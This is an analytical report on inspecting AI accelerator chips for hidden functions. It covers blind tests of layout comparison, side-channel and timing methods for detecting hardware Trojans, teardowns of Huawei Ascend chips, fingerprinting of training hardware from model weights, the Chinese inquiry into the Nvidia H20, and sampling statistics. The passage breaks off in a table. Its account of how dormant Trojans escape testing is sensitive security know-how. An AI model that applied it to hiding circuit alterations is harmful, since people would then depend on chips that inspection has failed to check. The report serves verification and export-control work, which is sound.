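Comparing a chip with a trusted reference costs much less than working out what its whole circuit does, but it is only useful if it finds alterations. Researchers can measure this with a blind test, in which the inspectors do not know what was altered. The test closest to a real inspection took place in Bochum, Germany, where a team from Ruhr University and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy compared four chips with layout files that one member had secretly changed.

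### Forty known differences

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test using several chips that Thorben Moos had designed during his doctorate and sent out for manufacture, so the team had both the chips and their layout files. Nobody could alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the files instead. The comparison still works the same way, because the software only looks for mismatches between the chip and the file. Moos's colleagues did not know what to look for or where.

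The chips came from 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, lists ten changes for each chip. Each change replaced one cell with a different cell of the same size. Four of the replaced cells were filler cells, which occupy gaps between working cells and have no logic function, and the other six were working standard cells.

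The inspectors prepared the chips with chemical and mechanical methods and took several thousand SEM images of the lowest layers from the back. They did not have to expose and image every level of wiring, which is most of the work in a full reconstruction, but they therefore checked the cells and not the connections above them.

Software then joined the overlapping images and aligned the layout file with them. The file gave the position and type of every cell, so the software could cut out each cell's picture and compare it with another cell of the same type on the same chip. It first compared the pictures directly, then compared the pattern of vias if necessary, and flagged a cell if the match was too poor (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*). Because the software compared cells with each other, the file didn't have to show what any cell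 looked like.

The inspectors found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 30 on the three older chips. The three they missed were all working cells on the 28 nm chip, the smallest node tested, where they found only three of the six changes that could affect the logic. Six changes are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent. The results on the older chips are stronger evidence, though a method that missed one change in ten would still find all 30 about 4 per cent of the time.

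There were also about 500 false alarms. The university's press release mentions them right after the results for the three older chips, and Tupe (2023), in *German Researchers Devise New Method to Detect Manipulations in Chips*, attributes them to those chips. The breakdown that Dorschel and colleagues give is different, with 343 of 496 on the 28 nm chip. This seems more reliable, since three of them worked on the original test. They also ran new software on the same images:

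| Chip | Working cells changed | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found by Dorschel and colleagues | False alarms, Dorschel and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The new software averages 50 examples of each cell type, while the old software used only one. It flags a cell only if some other type fits the picture clearly better than the type in the layout file. It found every changed working cell, which suggests that better software could have prevented the three misses. However, three people, including Moos, worked on both studies, so this was probably not a blind test. The results also depend heavily on how well the software suits the images. At 65 nm, the new software mistook bright specks for vias and raised more than 800 times as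 many false alarms as the old software.

Dorschel and colleagues also found that some changes look the same in images of this kind, and they expect the problem to be worse on newer chips. More sensitive electron imaging exists and could in principle tell some of these cases apart, but they expect it to be costly and difficult to do evenly across a whole die. The 2023 detection rate therefore applies to the changes Moos made, and an inspector shouldn't assume it holds for the hardest ones.

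The test used fairly modest equipment. Steffen Becker, who led the university's team, said that microscopes designed for imaging chips would give better pictures and that a clean room would keep off dust, so the team probably had neither. A speck of dust or a hair could cover a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. Dorschel and colleagues estimate that their analysis took about five hours for the 90 nm chip and 26 for the 28 nm chip on a laptop, which they describe as comparable to the running time of the 2023 software. Only two to four of those hours were a person's work. These figures exclude preparation and imaging.

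### Why an inspection would be harder

The inspectors in Bochum had a layout file they could trust except for the planted changes. A regulator examining a commercial accelerator has no such file unless the vendor provides one. It could sort the cells into types by appearance, as laboratories do when they recover a netlist, but it would have no record of which type belongs in each place. Comparing the accelerator's repeated processing blocks with one another would partly make up for this, but wouldn't help with the control circuits.

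The search area was also small. According to Tupe, the researchers inspected portions of about two square millimetres and looked only within the area that held standard cells. The H100's die is about 400 times as large as such a portion, and the difference in the number of cells is even greater because the H100 has a much higher transistor density than any of the four chips.

More recent work on layout comparison has used even smaller areas. In *DEEP-LENS*, Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2026) trained a neural network to turn noisy SEM images of a microprocessor into clean drawings that software can compare with the layout. They report more than 91 per cent accuracy in detecting changed shapes. Their images covered a square 156 micrometres wide, about one five-hundredth of the die, at 23 nm per pixel. A pixel that size would be wider than the finest wires on an H100. It would also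 take more than 33,000 such squares to cover an H100 die, and 91 per cent accuracy could leave many mistakes in each.

Even the newest Bochum chip, at 28 nm, was several generations older than the H100. It had the most false alarms of the four chips and the only misses, although the results didn't worsen steadily with each newer node, since the 90 nm chip had more false alarms than the 65 and 40 nm chips. The university's researchers partly blamed image quality for the 28 nm results. A state laboratory could buy a better microscope and keep its specimens cleaner, but nobody has published the same kind of test on a 4 or 3 nm chip, so it is unknown whether these improvements would be enough to match the older chips' results.

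### False alarms on an accelerator

Ruhr University Bochum says the team examined more than 1.5 million standard cells and calls the number of false alarms very good. At the same rate per cell, an accelerator would produce millions:

- Rate in the test: 496 ÷ 1,500,000 ≈ 0.033 per cent, or one in about 3,000 cells
- H100, with 20 billion gates: about 6.6 million false alarms
- Rubin, with 84 billion gates: about 28 million false alarms

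This estimate extrapolates from small, older chips, and nobody has measured the false-alarm rate on an accelerator. The gate counts assume four transistors per gate, which is probably too few. They also ignore the fact that a large share of the transistors are in memory arrays, which designers don't build from standard cells. If half of the H100's transistors were in memory and the rest averaged ten per cell, the chip would have 4 billion cells and about 1.3 million false alarms.

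The false-alarm rate per cell could also be higher. If the 28 nm chip had a quarter of the 1.5 million cells, its own rate would be about one in 1,100. At that rate, the H100 would produce about 18 million false alarms if it has 20 billion gates.

A state could still check them all. If a person needs ten to thirty seconds to look at each flagged cell, 6.6 million alarms would take 10 to 31 person-years. Correcting the images for a full reconstruction would take 39 to 231 person-years on the same assumptions. With two specimens, the inspector could look first at cells flagged on both. That would leave about 2,200 of the 6.6 million if false alarms occurred at random, and many more in practice. The shortcut fails if somebody has altered only one of the two chips.

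Almost everything the inspector checks would be harmless. On the 28 nm chip, the 2023 software flagged 346 working cells along with three real changes, or about 115 false alarms for each change. If an H100 had a single altered cell among 6.6 million false alarms, a tired reviewer could easily dismiss it.

Missed changes are a worse problem than false alarms, because extra reviewers only look at cells that the software has flagged. An inspector can make the software flag weaker mismatches, which reduces misses but increases false alarms. To choose a sensible setting, the inspector would have to plant known differences in the reference, as Moos did, and count how many the laboratory finds. This test costs little once the images exist, and a regulator could require it from any contractor that reports a clean result.

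### Electrical testing

Delayering can cover only a few chips, but electrical testing leaves the chip intact, so an inspector could apply it to every unit in a building. The tester sends chosen inputs to the working chip, checks the outputs, and often measures its voltage, current and speed. This finds ordinary faults and any alteration that affects a result or measurement during the test.

The inspector needs to know the right answers but doesn't necessarily need a trusted chip to get them. Any other computer can supply them for matrix multiplication, but for the circuits that start the chip, manage its power or check its firmware, they depend on specifications that the vendor usually keeps secret.

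A hidden function can also stay inactive throughout the test. *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans* (Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) explains that an alteration is typically triggered by a rare condition and has almost no effect until then. If the trigger were one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need 585 years to try them all. Some alterations never change an output and instead, for example, leak information through the chip's power use.

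Manufacturing variation limits which alterations measurements can detect. Two chips from the same wafer differ slightly in how fast their transistors switch and how much current they draw, so a manufacturer has to accept a range of values. Tests against that range will miss an alteration whose effect falls inside it. *Silicon Demonstration Of Hardware Trojan Design And Detection In Wireless Cryptographic Ics* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2017) confirmed this with measurements on 40 manufactured chips. Two alterations leaked a secret key, yet production tests of both the digital and the radio circuits could not detect them. The chips came from a 350 nm process, but manufacturers of newer chips also have to allow for variation. Narrowing the accepted range would catch more alterations but also reject more unaltered chips.

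Some electrical tests are more sensitive because they measure timing inside the chip. In *Hardware Trojan Detection by Delay and Electromagnetic Measurements*, Ngo, Exurville and colleagues (2015) shortened a chip's clock period in steps of 35 trillionths of a second until its results became wrong, which showed how long signals took to travel along different paths. They used an FPGA so that they could load the same encryption circuit with and without an unwanted addition. Additions that took up 0.19 and 0.36 per cent of the FPGA changed some delays by as much as a billionth of a second, even though neither was active. The added circuit and the original shared a power supply, which helped detection because one could affect the other without a direct connection.

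This result is promising, but the clean and altered versions ran on the same physical FPGA, so the comparison avoided the differences between chips that an inspector would face. The inspector would also need to control the clock, which a commercial accelerator may not allow.

### Comparing signals with a trusted chip

The current a chip draws and the weak electromagnetic field it emits depend on which transistors are switching, so extra circuitry can change them even if every output stays correct. The inspector runs the same task on a suspect chip and a trusted one and compares these signals. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) defines the trusted sample, or golden chip, as one known to meet its specification and to contain no malicious changes.

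In a second experiment, Ngo and colleagues tested how well this works when the suspect and trusted chips are separate devices. They used eight 65 nm FPGAs of the same model. On each they loaded a clean encryption circuit and then three altered versions, with additions equal to 0.5, 1.0 and 1.7 per cent of the circuit. They kept the original circuit's layout the same in every version, and a socket let them swap the FPGAs without moving the probe. They averaged each recording over 1,000 repetitions with the same input, which removed most of the measurement noise, leaving mainly the difference between chips and the effect of the addition.

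On a single FPGA the addition was easy to see. Across eight it was not, because the clean chips also differed from one another. Ngo and colleagues modelled this spread as a bell curve with standard deviation σ and assumed that an addition shifts the whole curve by a distance μ. With the threshold halfway between the clean and altered averages, the two kinds of mistake are equally likely:

P(miss) = P(false alarm) = ½ − ½ erf(μ ÷ 2√2σ)

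Here erf is the error function, a standard way of calculating the area under a bell curve. The table gives their calculated miss rates, the shift each implies, and the number of transistors that would make up the same share of an H100.

| Size of addition | Miss rate | Shift, μ ÷ σ | Same share of an H100 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 26% | 1.3 | 400 million transistors |
| 1.0% | 17% | 1.9 | 800 million transistors |
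| 1.7% | 5% | 3.3 | 1.4 billion transistors |

The experiment isolates manufacturing variation well but measures it on only eight chips. If that variation follows a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from a third smaller than the estimate to twice as large. The true miss rate, estimated at 5 per cent, could therefore be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 21 per cent. Ngo and colleagues suggest repeating the work with many more FPGAs.

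The false-alarm rate would be hard to manage in a large fleet. Among 10,000 clean chips, the threshold for detecting the largest addition would flag about 500, and the threshold for the smallest about 2,600. Taking apart all 500 would cost about $15 million in chips alone, at $30,000 each. An inspector would do better to rank the chips by their signals and delayer only the few most unusual ones.

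The size of the alteration is a bigger obstacle. The 40,000-transistor licence check in Ansari's paper would be 10,000 times smaller, as a share of the H100, than the smallest addition in this experiment. A probe that measured signals from only a small region would help, because the signals would come from less legitimate circuitry. For the licence check to make up 0.5 per cent of that region, the region could be only about 0.3 millimetres wide. Covering the die would take thousands of probe positions, probably with the cooler off and the chip still running.

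Comparing a single suspect chip against a larger number of trusted chips wouldn't help much. It would give a better average for clean chips, but the suspect would still differ randomly from that average. A larger number could help if a factory had altered a whole batch, since an inspector could then compare the average of many suspects with the average of many trusted chips. Even then, ordinary differences between production batches might look like an alteration.

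### A radio signal and a better result

Nguyen and colleagues improved on the ordinary electromagnetic comparison by sending a radio signal at the chip and measuring the reflection. A transistor reflects the signal differently when it is on than when it is off, so the reflection depends on the state of the circuit and not only on brief bursts of current. This makes it easier to detect circuitry that is waiting and almost inactive. The inspector can also strengthen the signal, choose a frequency with little interference, and aim at part of the chip.

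They trained their method on one FPGA and tested it on nine others of the same type. It detected the dormant additions in every altered measurement and raised no false alarms on clean ones. This is much better than the 2015 result and suggests that the approach can work despite manufacturing variation. Nine chips are still too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 10 per cent per chip, nine clean chips would all pass about 39 per cent of the time. The addition's size and position on the chip also mattered here.

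The published tests use FPGAs because a researcher can load a clean circuit and an altered one on the same chip and know exactly how they differ. Accelerators vary in more ways. The H100, for example, has 12 unused processing blocks, about 8 per cent of the total, and they may not be the same ones on every unit. Two unaltered chips could therefore differ by far more than the 1.7 per cent addition that Ngo and colleagues could usually detect. Firmware versions and power settings can also change the signals. The inspector would have to match all of these before comparing two units.

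### Finding a chip to trust

The trusted chip is the hardest thing for an outsider to get. Nguyen and colleagues admit that assuming one is often unrealistic, and say they did so to compare two kinds of signal fairly. The surest way to establish that a chip is clean is to delayer it, which destroys it, so an inspector would have to record its signals first. If the examination found nothing wrong, the recordings would become the reference for other units. They would be only as trustworthy as that examination, and a full one could cost from $14 million to $142 million.

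*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) proposes a method that does not need a trusted chip for comparison. The software turns each electromagnetic recording into a picture of how its frequencies change over time, sorts the pictures into groups, and estimates how distinct the groups are. An unexpected second group would be a reason to investigate. But the method depends on some recordings differing from the rest, so a function that never became active during the measurements might not produce a second group.

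The value of such comparisons depends on whom the inspector suspects. If someone may have tampered with one shipment, chips bought anonymously elsewhere are a reasonable reference, even though nobody has proved them clean. If a factory may have altered some production runs, the same is true of chips from other runs, provided the inspector can get them. If the vendor designed the unwanted function into every chip, there would be no clean chip to compare against.

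## What outsiders have learned about AI chips on sale

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between a whole commercial accelerator and a trusted copy. Companies, academics and journalists have used cheaper methods to study AI chips on sale, and most of what they have learned helps to show which chip somebody has. The table sorts the public evidence by the five things an inspector might want to know.

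| Question | Public evidence about AI chips on sale |
|---|---|
| Which chip is it? | Teardowns, timing tests, monitoring data, traces in AI models |
| Does it contain a particular block? | Large blocks in die photographs, caches and arithmetic units from timing |
| Does it match a trusted reference? | No known comparison of a whole die |
| What does the whole circuit do? | No known netlist |
| Is every chip in a fleet free of hidden functions? | None |

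### Opening Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend accelerators are China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's. American rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020, so the identity of an Ascend die's manufacturer matters legally as well as technically.

Reuters reported in October 2024 that TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a processor die made by TSMC. Many analysts had assumed that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, made the 910B. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company whose chip matched the die, and Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. A year later Bloomberg reported that TechInsights had also found TSMC dies in the newer 910C, along with an older type of high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC said the dies seemed to date from before it cut off the supply.

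A laboratory can identify the factory that made a chip because each manufacturing process has its own dimensions, such as the spacing of the transistors and the size of a memory cell. A laboratory that has already measured a 7 nm chip from TSMC can compare those measurements with a cross-section of the new die. Memory is usually easier to identify, since its makers tend to put identifying marks on their dies.

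Outsiders can measure die area with little more than a photograph that includes a scale. In 2019 Huawei gave 456 square millimetres for the main die of the original Ascend 910, and the figure usually quoted for the 910B is about 665. If that figure is right, the 910B is a new design rather than a relabelled 910.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, repeats an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Teardowns show that some TSMC dies reached Huawei's packages, but they can't support that number because they cover only the samples examined.

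The Ascend teardowns are good evidence about where the chip's parts came from, but they don't show that it is free of hidden functions. Public accounts of the teardowns describe no netlist and no search for such functions. TechInsights' customers mostly pay to learn who made a part, by what process and at what cost, and recovering the full circuit would be a far larger job.

### Timing small programs

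Researchers can learn other things from a chip that still runs. In microbenchmarking, they write and time very small programs that each exercise one part of the chip.

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. To measure one, a researcher fills a stretch of memory with a list in which each entry holds the address of the next, then runs a program that follows the list. The program can't begin a read until the previous one has finished, so the total time divided by the number of reads is the delay of a single read. The researcher then repeats the test with longer lists. The delay stays almost constant while the list fits in the cache and rises sharply once it doesn't, so the length at which it rises gives the size of the cache.

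Luo, Fan and colleagues made measurements of this kind on an H100 in *Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking* (2024). A read took roughly 40 clock cycles from the nearest cache, 260 from the next and 480 from main memory. These differences are too large for a tester to confuse one level of memory with another.

Outsiders can count arithmetic units in a similar way. If a processing block peaks at 128 independent multiplications per cycle, however many the program gives it, it probably has 128 multipliers available. Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran applied such tests to Nvidia's next generation in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025), though on a gaming card rather than a data-centre chip.

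Commercial laboratories also test chips by running them. TechInsights' *NVIDIA HGX B300 Benchmarking for AI Infrastructure* describes tests of AI training, inference and communication between chips on a server with eight B300s, the upgraded Blackwell chip. An export-control agency could use similar tests to check whether a seized accelerator performs like the chip named on its label.

Timing tests, like ordinary electrical tests, cannot detect a function that stays idle. A shutdown circuit that responds only to one particular message is not used in reading memory or multiplying numbers, so those operations take the same number of cycles with or without it.

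Timing tests would also miss some active functions. For example, a meter beside the multiplier can count multiplications without slowing it. Timing is better at finding the parts that make a chip fast, which are also the parts vendors are most willing to advertise.

### What an outsider can learn from firmware

Those timing programs all depend on firmware to start the chip, set its clock speed and manage its power. A shutdown function might exist only in that firmware, using circuits the chip already needs to reset itself or cut its power.

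Such a function needs little new hardware. For example, CSIS estimates that a firmware update to let Nvidia's chips perform rapid location checks would cost under $1 million. The system would also need 100 to 500 trusted servers around the world to exchange messages with the chips, and these would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

Vendors protect firmware in two ways, which restrict outsiders differently. One is signing, in which the vendor computes a short digest of the firmware file and processes it with a secret key to produce a signature. The chip holds the matching public key and refuses any file whose signature doesn't match. This protects customers from firmware from anyone else, but it doesn't stop anyone from reading the file. A valid signature shows only that the vendor approved the code, so it doesn't reassure a regulator who suspects the vendor.

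Without the key to an encrypted code file, an outsider can see its size and perhaps its version number but can't read its contents. They can still compare the file with the one other customers received. A difference would be worth asking about, but a match would show only that everyone received the same code.

Even unencrypted firmware usually comes as machine code, without the names and comments its programmers used. Nvidia published the source code for part of its Linux driver in 2022, which helps, but closed-source firmware still handles much of the chip's management. Britain's evaluation centre for Huawei equipment could study source code only because Huawei supplied it. An outsider without such help can observe what the firmware does, but, as with timing, it may behave differently later.

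### Chips that report themselves

In 2026 researchers identified restricted chips without access to the hardware. The simplest case involved the Israeli security firm Lava and DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia program that data-centre operators use to monitor their GPUs. Markovic (2026) explains in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* that the program reports temperature, power use and errors, along with each GPU's exact model and unique identification number. Operators intend these reports for internal use, but some leave them open to the internet without a password.

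Lava scanned for such servers four times between March and May 2026. It found more than 2,000, belonging to nearly 300 organisations. The servers reported over 12,000 different GPUs in total, including 5,274 in the US, the most of any country.

Liu's *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* tied 32 B300 chips to the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. Nvidia can't sell these chips to China without an American licence. In its reply to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, Nvidia did not dispute the finding, but called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has.

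This evidence identifies the model precisely and distinguishes one unit from another, which an image of the die can't do. It is much weaker evidence of where the chips are. The Vanguard's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) relays Lava's cautions that an internet address doesn't prove location, because a server abroad can route its traffic through China, and that the finding doesn't establish that anyone broke export rules. The identification number is also only reported by software, and an operator who wanted to mislead an inspector would have good reason to change the software's output or, more simply, close the connection.

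The published counts also disagree: Markovic gives 1,967 exposed GPUs in China, while The Vanguard gives 4,724, of which 374 were Blackwell chips. Different scans or rules for assigning a country might explain the gap, but neither article explains it. The disagreement matters for judging how common such chips are in China, but it has little bearing on whether Lava saw the 32 B300s, which are a small part of either total. Scans like these would be a poor way to estimate the total even if the counts agreed, because they find only chips that careless operators have left exposed.

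Paper records can fill part of the gap. A Business Times article about Nvidia Blackwell chips at a site in China describes how Bloomberg found a server rack's serial number in loan documents from a company at a Shanghai data centre. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database, which returned the manufacturer, Gigabyte, and a model name that matches a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Serial numbers are easy to copy, but the company had offered the rack to a bank as collateral, which, unlike Lava's data, ties the number to a place and an owner.

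### Traces of a chip in a model's weights

The other case needed no connection to the chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, uses only models that their developers have published. DePue concludes that six recent models from four Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group) were trained on Blackwell chips.

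A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine its output. Before training, software sets them to seemingly random values, which a formula generates from a number called the seed. The same seed and settings always give the same values. A GPU divides this work among many threads that run in parallel, and the number of threads determines which weight gets each value.

In *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, Kasanmascheff repeats DePue's simplified example, in which the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while the first of 40 workers fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Anyone who recovers enough of the original values can therefore work out the number of workers.

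On a real chip the number depends on how many main processing blocks are switched on. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, each block supplies 2,048 threads on both generations:

- Hopper, 132 blocks: 132 × 2,048 = 270,336 threads
- Blackwell B200 or B300, 148 blocks: 303,104 threads
- Blackwell GB200 or GB300, 152 blocks: 311,296 threads

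Nvidia's decision to switch off some of the H100's blocks therefore leaves a recognisable mark on models.

Training overwrites most of the starting values, but weights for symbols that never appear in the training data keep theirs. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for those that reproduced the surviving values. With so many attempts, some will match fairly well by luck, and he calculated that the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest result for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it, too far for chance to be a serious explanation.

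He also ran the process on actual chips, and *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian account of the work, gives the details. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit. Another 16 rows matched closely, and training had partly changed the remaining eight. An H100 reproduced none of them. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, while the B300 failed.

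The broader check used 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware, and the results from DePue's method matched in all 24 cases. This is strong support, though a method that was wrong for one model in ten would still get all 24 right about 8 per cent of the time. The answers were public beforehand, so this was not a blind test like the one in Bochum. Encouragingly, the method also found no Nvidia pattern in a model that Meituan says it trained entirely on other chips.

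There has been little independent checking so far. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report, says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the results, but DePue does not name them. Two days after publication, the public code included data for only five sets of weights, and no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips. Repeating them requires the models, the code and a rented GPU, which is less than most chip analysis requires.

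DePue found that one other kind of chip, AMD's MI300X, could leave the same pattern. It has 304 processing units, and it reproduced the Blackwell layout when he activated only 148 or 152 of them. He ruled it out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash from finer numerical differences and considers it very unlikely for the other five. That seems reasonable, since few people would switch off half of an expensive chip, and AMD's chip is also restricted.

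The larger uncertainty is which chips trained the model after its starting values were set. A developer could create those values on one machine in an hour, then train the model for months on others. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may be an example. DePue's method matches it to the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia usually sells in large racks. But according to The Information's sources, as relayed by Tom's Hardware, Moonshot trained it on linked eight-chip Blackwell servers, which normally use the B200 or B300. Both could be true if Moonshot created the starting values on one kind of machine and trained the model on the other. The sources could also be wrong about the servers.

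The method can't locate the chips either. A Chinese company may have rented them in another country, which appears to be legal, according to Tom's Hardware. DePue says his findings don't establish how the companies got access or whether anyone violated export controls. The method also can't distinguish closely related products. The H800, H100 and H200 leave the same pattern, which is a problem for an export-control agency because American rules have treated them differently.

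His estimates of how many chips the companies used are much less reliable than the identification. They depend on assumptions about the length and efficiency of training, and they seem to have changed between versions. In one version of the report, the best estimates for five training runs total 6,600 to 9,250 chips. Barik, in The Indian Express, gives about 12,000, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes that the researchers are not confident in these estimates.

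DePue's method is useful to a regulator because it works even when developers don't disclose their chips. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* reports that, for more than 40 per cent of the models it analysed, there is no recoverable public evidence of which chips were used in training. The method needs published weights, so it can't fill that gap for closed models. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2025) proposes a way to identify the type of GPU running a closed model from the model's behaviour alone. That would identify the chip running the model now, which may be quite different from the one used to train it.

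### The H20 inquiry

In the best-known government inquiry into an AI accelerator, the Chinese government wanted to know whether an Nvidia chip contained a way to track or disable it. Everyone agreed that the chip was the H20, a slower member of the Hopper generation that Nvidia designed to sell in China while complying with American export limits.

The dispute began at a difficult time for Nvidia. In April 2025 the American government required a licence for H20 exports, and the company expected to write off up to $5.5 billion. In May, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exporters to build location verification into advanced chips. In July Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales because the government had promised to grant licences.

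On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator said that serious security problems with Nvidia's chips had come to light. As grounds, it said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking, location and remote shutdown technologies were "mature". It cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and told Nvidia to explain the "backdoor security risks" and hand over supporting documents.

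Neither reason is a finding about the H20. The lawmakers described what they wanted future chips to do. The experts' claim is closer to evidence, but the statement named no expert, circuit or test.

Nvidia immediately denied the allegation. *China Investigates NVIDIA's H20 Chips for Surveillance Risks* (Ticong, 2025) reports that a spokesperson said the company's hardware has no backdoors. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, then published a blog post whose title, as quoted by PC Gamer, begins "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches." He argued that any hacker who learned to operate a built-in kill switch could use it.

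The pressure continued without any technical details. In August a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster called the H20 unsafe. Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work, and Nvidia reportedly asked suppliers to pause production. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

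President Trump meanwhile loosened American export policy, announcing in December that Nvidia could sell the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 per cent payment to the US government. Both the H20 and the H200 were legal to export on those terms by November 2026, according to *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* in The Financial Express.

No technical findings from the inquiry seem to be public. The regulator has released no die images, firmware analysis or recordings of suspicious network traffic, and the documents it demanded from Nvidia have not been published either.

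China's case is stronger than the lack of evidence suggests. Nvidia controls the firmware, customers can't fully inspect it, and members of the US Congress were openly asking for location checks. The estimate that a cheap firmware update could add such checks supports the experts' general point. Reuters later reported, according to PC Gamer, that Nvidia had built location-tracking software that uses security features already in its chips. A cautious government could reasonably decide not to depend on a supplier in that position, whatever a laboratory found in the H20.

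But the regulator referred to security problems that had already come to light, and being able to add a function later doesn't show that a chip has it now. Nvidia's defenders can also point out that the bill had not become law. Ticong calls it a law, but CSIS describes a draft that avoided requiring kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. Shilov, a journalist at Tom's Hardware, adds that reading a chip's operating data doesn't weaken its cryptographic protections. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia had not released its location tool as of October 2026. Nvidia would also have risked one of its largest markets by hiding such a function in a chip it designed for that market.

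The regulator could have tested part of the accusation cheaply. CSIS notes that advanced chips have no network connection of their own, so an H20 would have to report its location through the server around it. The regulator could have put servers on an isolated network and recorded everything they tried to send. If it had found unexplained messages, other laboratories could have repeated the test to check the result. Finding none would have been weaker evidence, because a function might stay inactive until it received a command, and a shutdown triggered by a timer would need no message.

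The regulator's silence could mean that it found nothing, never opened a chip, or found something it preferred to keep secret. China had a strong motive to publish clear proof, which would have damaged Nvidia around the world and helped Huawei, so the silence is some evidence that the regulator found none. It is much weaker evidence that the H20 is clean, because nobody outside the inquiry knows how hard the regulator looked.

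## How far a clean result can be generalised

Suppose the Chinese regulator took an H20 apart and found nothing wrong. How far that result applies to the H20s still running in Chinese servers depends on how those chips could have been altered.

### Every chip or only some

A factory prints the layers of a chip with masks, plates that carry each layer's pattern. It uses the same masks for a great many chips, so if an alteration is in the masks, examining one chip of each revision may be enough, provided the laboratory would notice it. If somebody altered only selected chips, the inspector also has to pick one of those to find the alteration.

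One formula covers both cases. Let f be the share of chips in the fleet that carry the alteration, s the chance that the laboratory detects it in a chip that has it, and n the number of chips examined, picked at random:

- Chance that one examination finds the alteration: sf
- Chance that one examination misses it or meets an unaltered chip: 1 − sf
- Chance that this happens n times in a row: (1 − sf)ⁿ
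- Chance of catching at least one altered chip: 1 − (1 − sf)ⁿ

An alteration in the masks affects every chip made from them (f = 1), so a laboratory that examines one chip will detect it with probability s, the chance of finding the alteration in a chip that has it. If only selected chips were altered, the affected fraction f may be tiny, and even a laboratory that never misses an alteration (s = 1) would need a large sample size n to have a good chance of finding an altered chip.

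### Sixty clean chips

Assume for now that the laboratory never misses an altered chip, so s = 1. If 4.9 per cent of a large fleet were altered, sixty randomly chosen chips would all test clean about one time in twenty, and less often if the share were larger. If all sixty do test clean, the inspector can therefore rule out shares above 4.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. In a fleet of 100,000, up to about 4,900 chips could still be altered.

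If every chip in a random sample is clean, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of chips that are not clean is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. To get this bound down to 0.1 per cent, the inspector has to destroy about 3,000 chips and find them all clean.

The formula treats each pick as independent, which is accurate enough when the sample is a small part of the fleet. For larger samples there is an exact version, which Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, use for audits of private datasets. If k of N items are bad and the auditor examines n, the chance of picking at least one bad item is:

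1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When only one item is bad, the expression reduces to n ÷ N. An inspector who wants a 95 per cent chance of finding one altered chip among 100,000 therefore has to destroy 95,000 of them.

The table prices these samples at $30,000 a chip. The last column instead uses the earlier estimate that examining one block costs $0.3 million to $2.4 million, including the chips, when the equipment is already in place.

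| Clean sample rules out, at 95% confidence | Chips examined | Chips alone | Examining one block in each |
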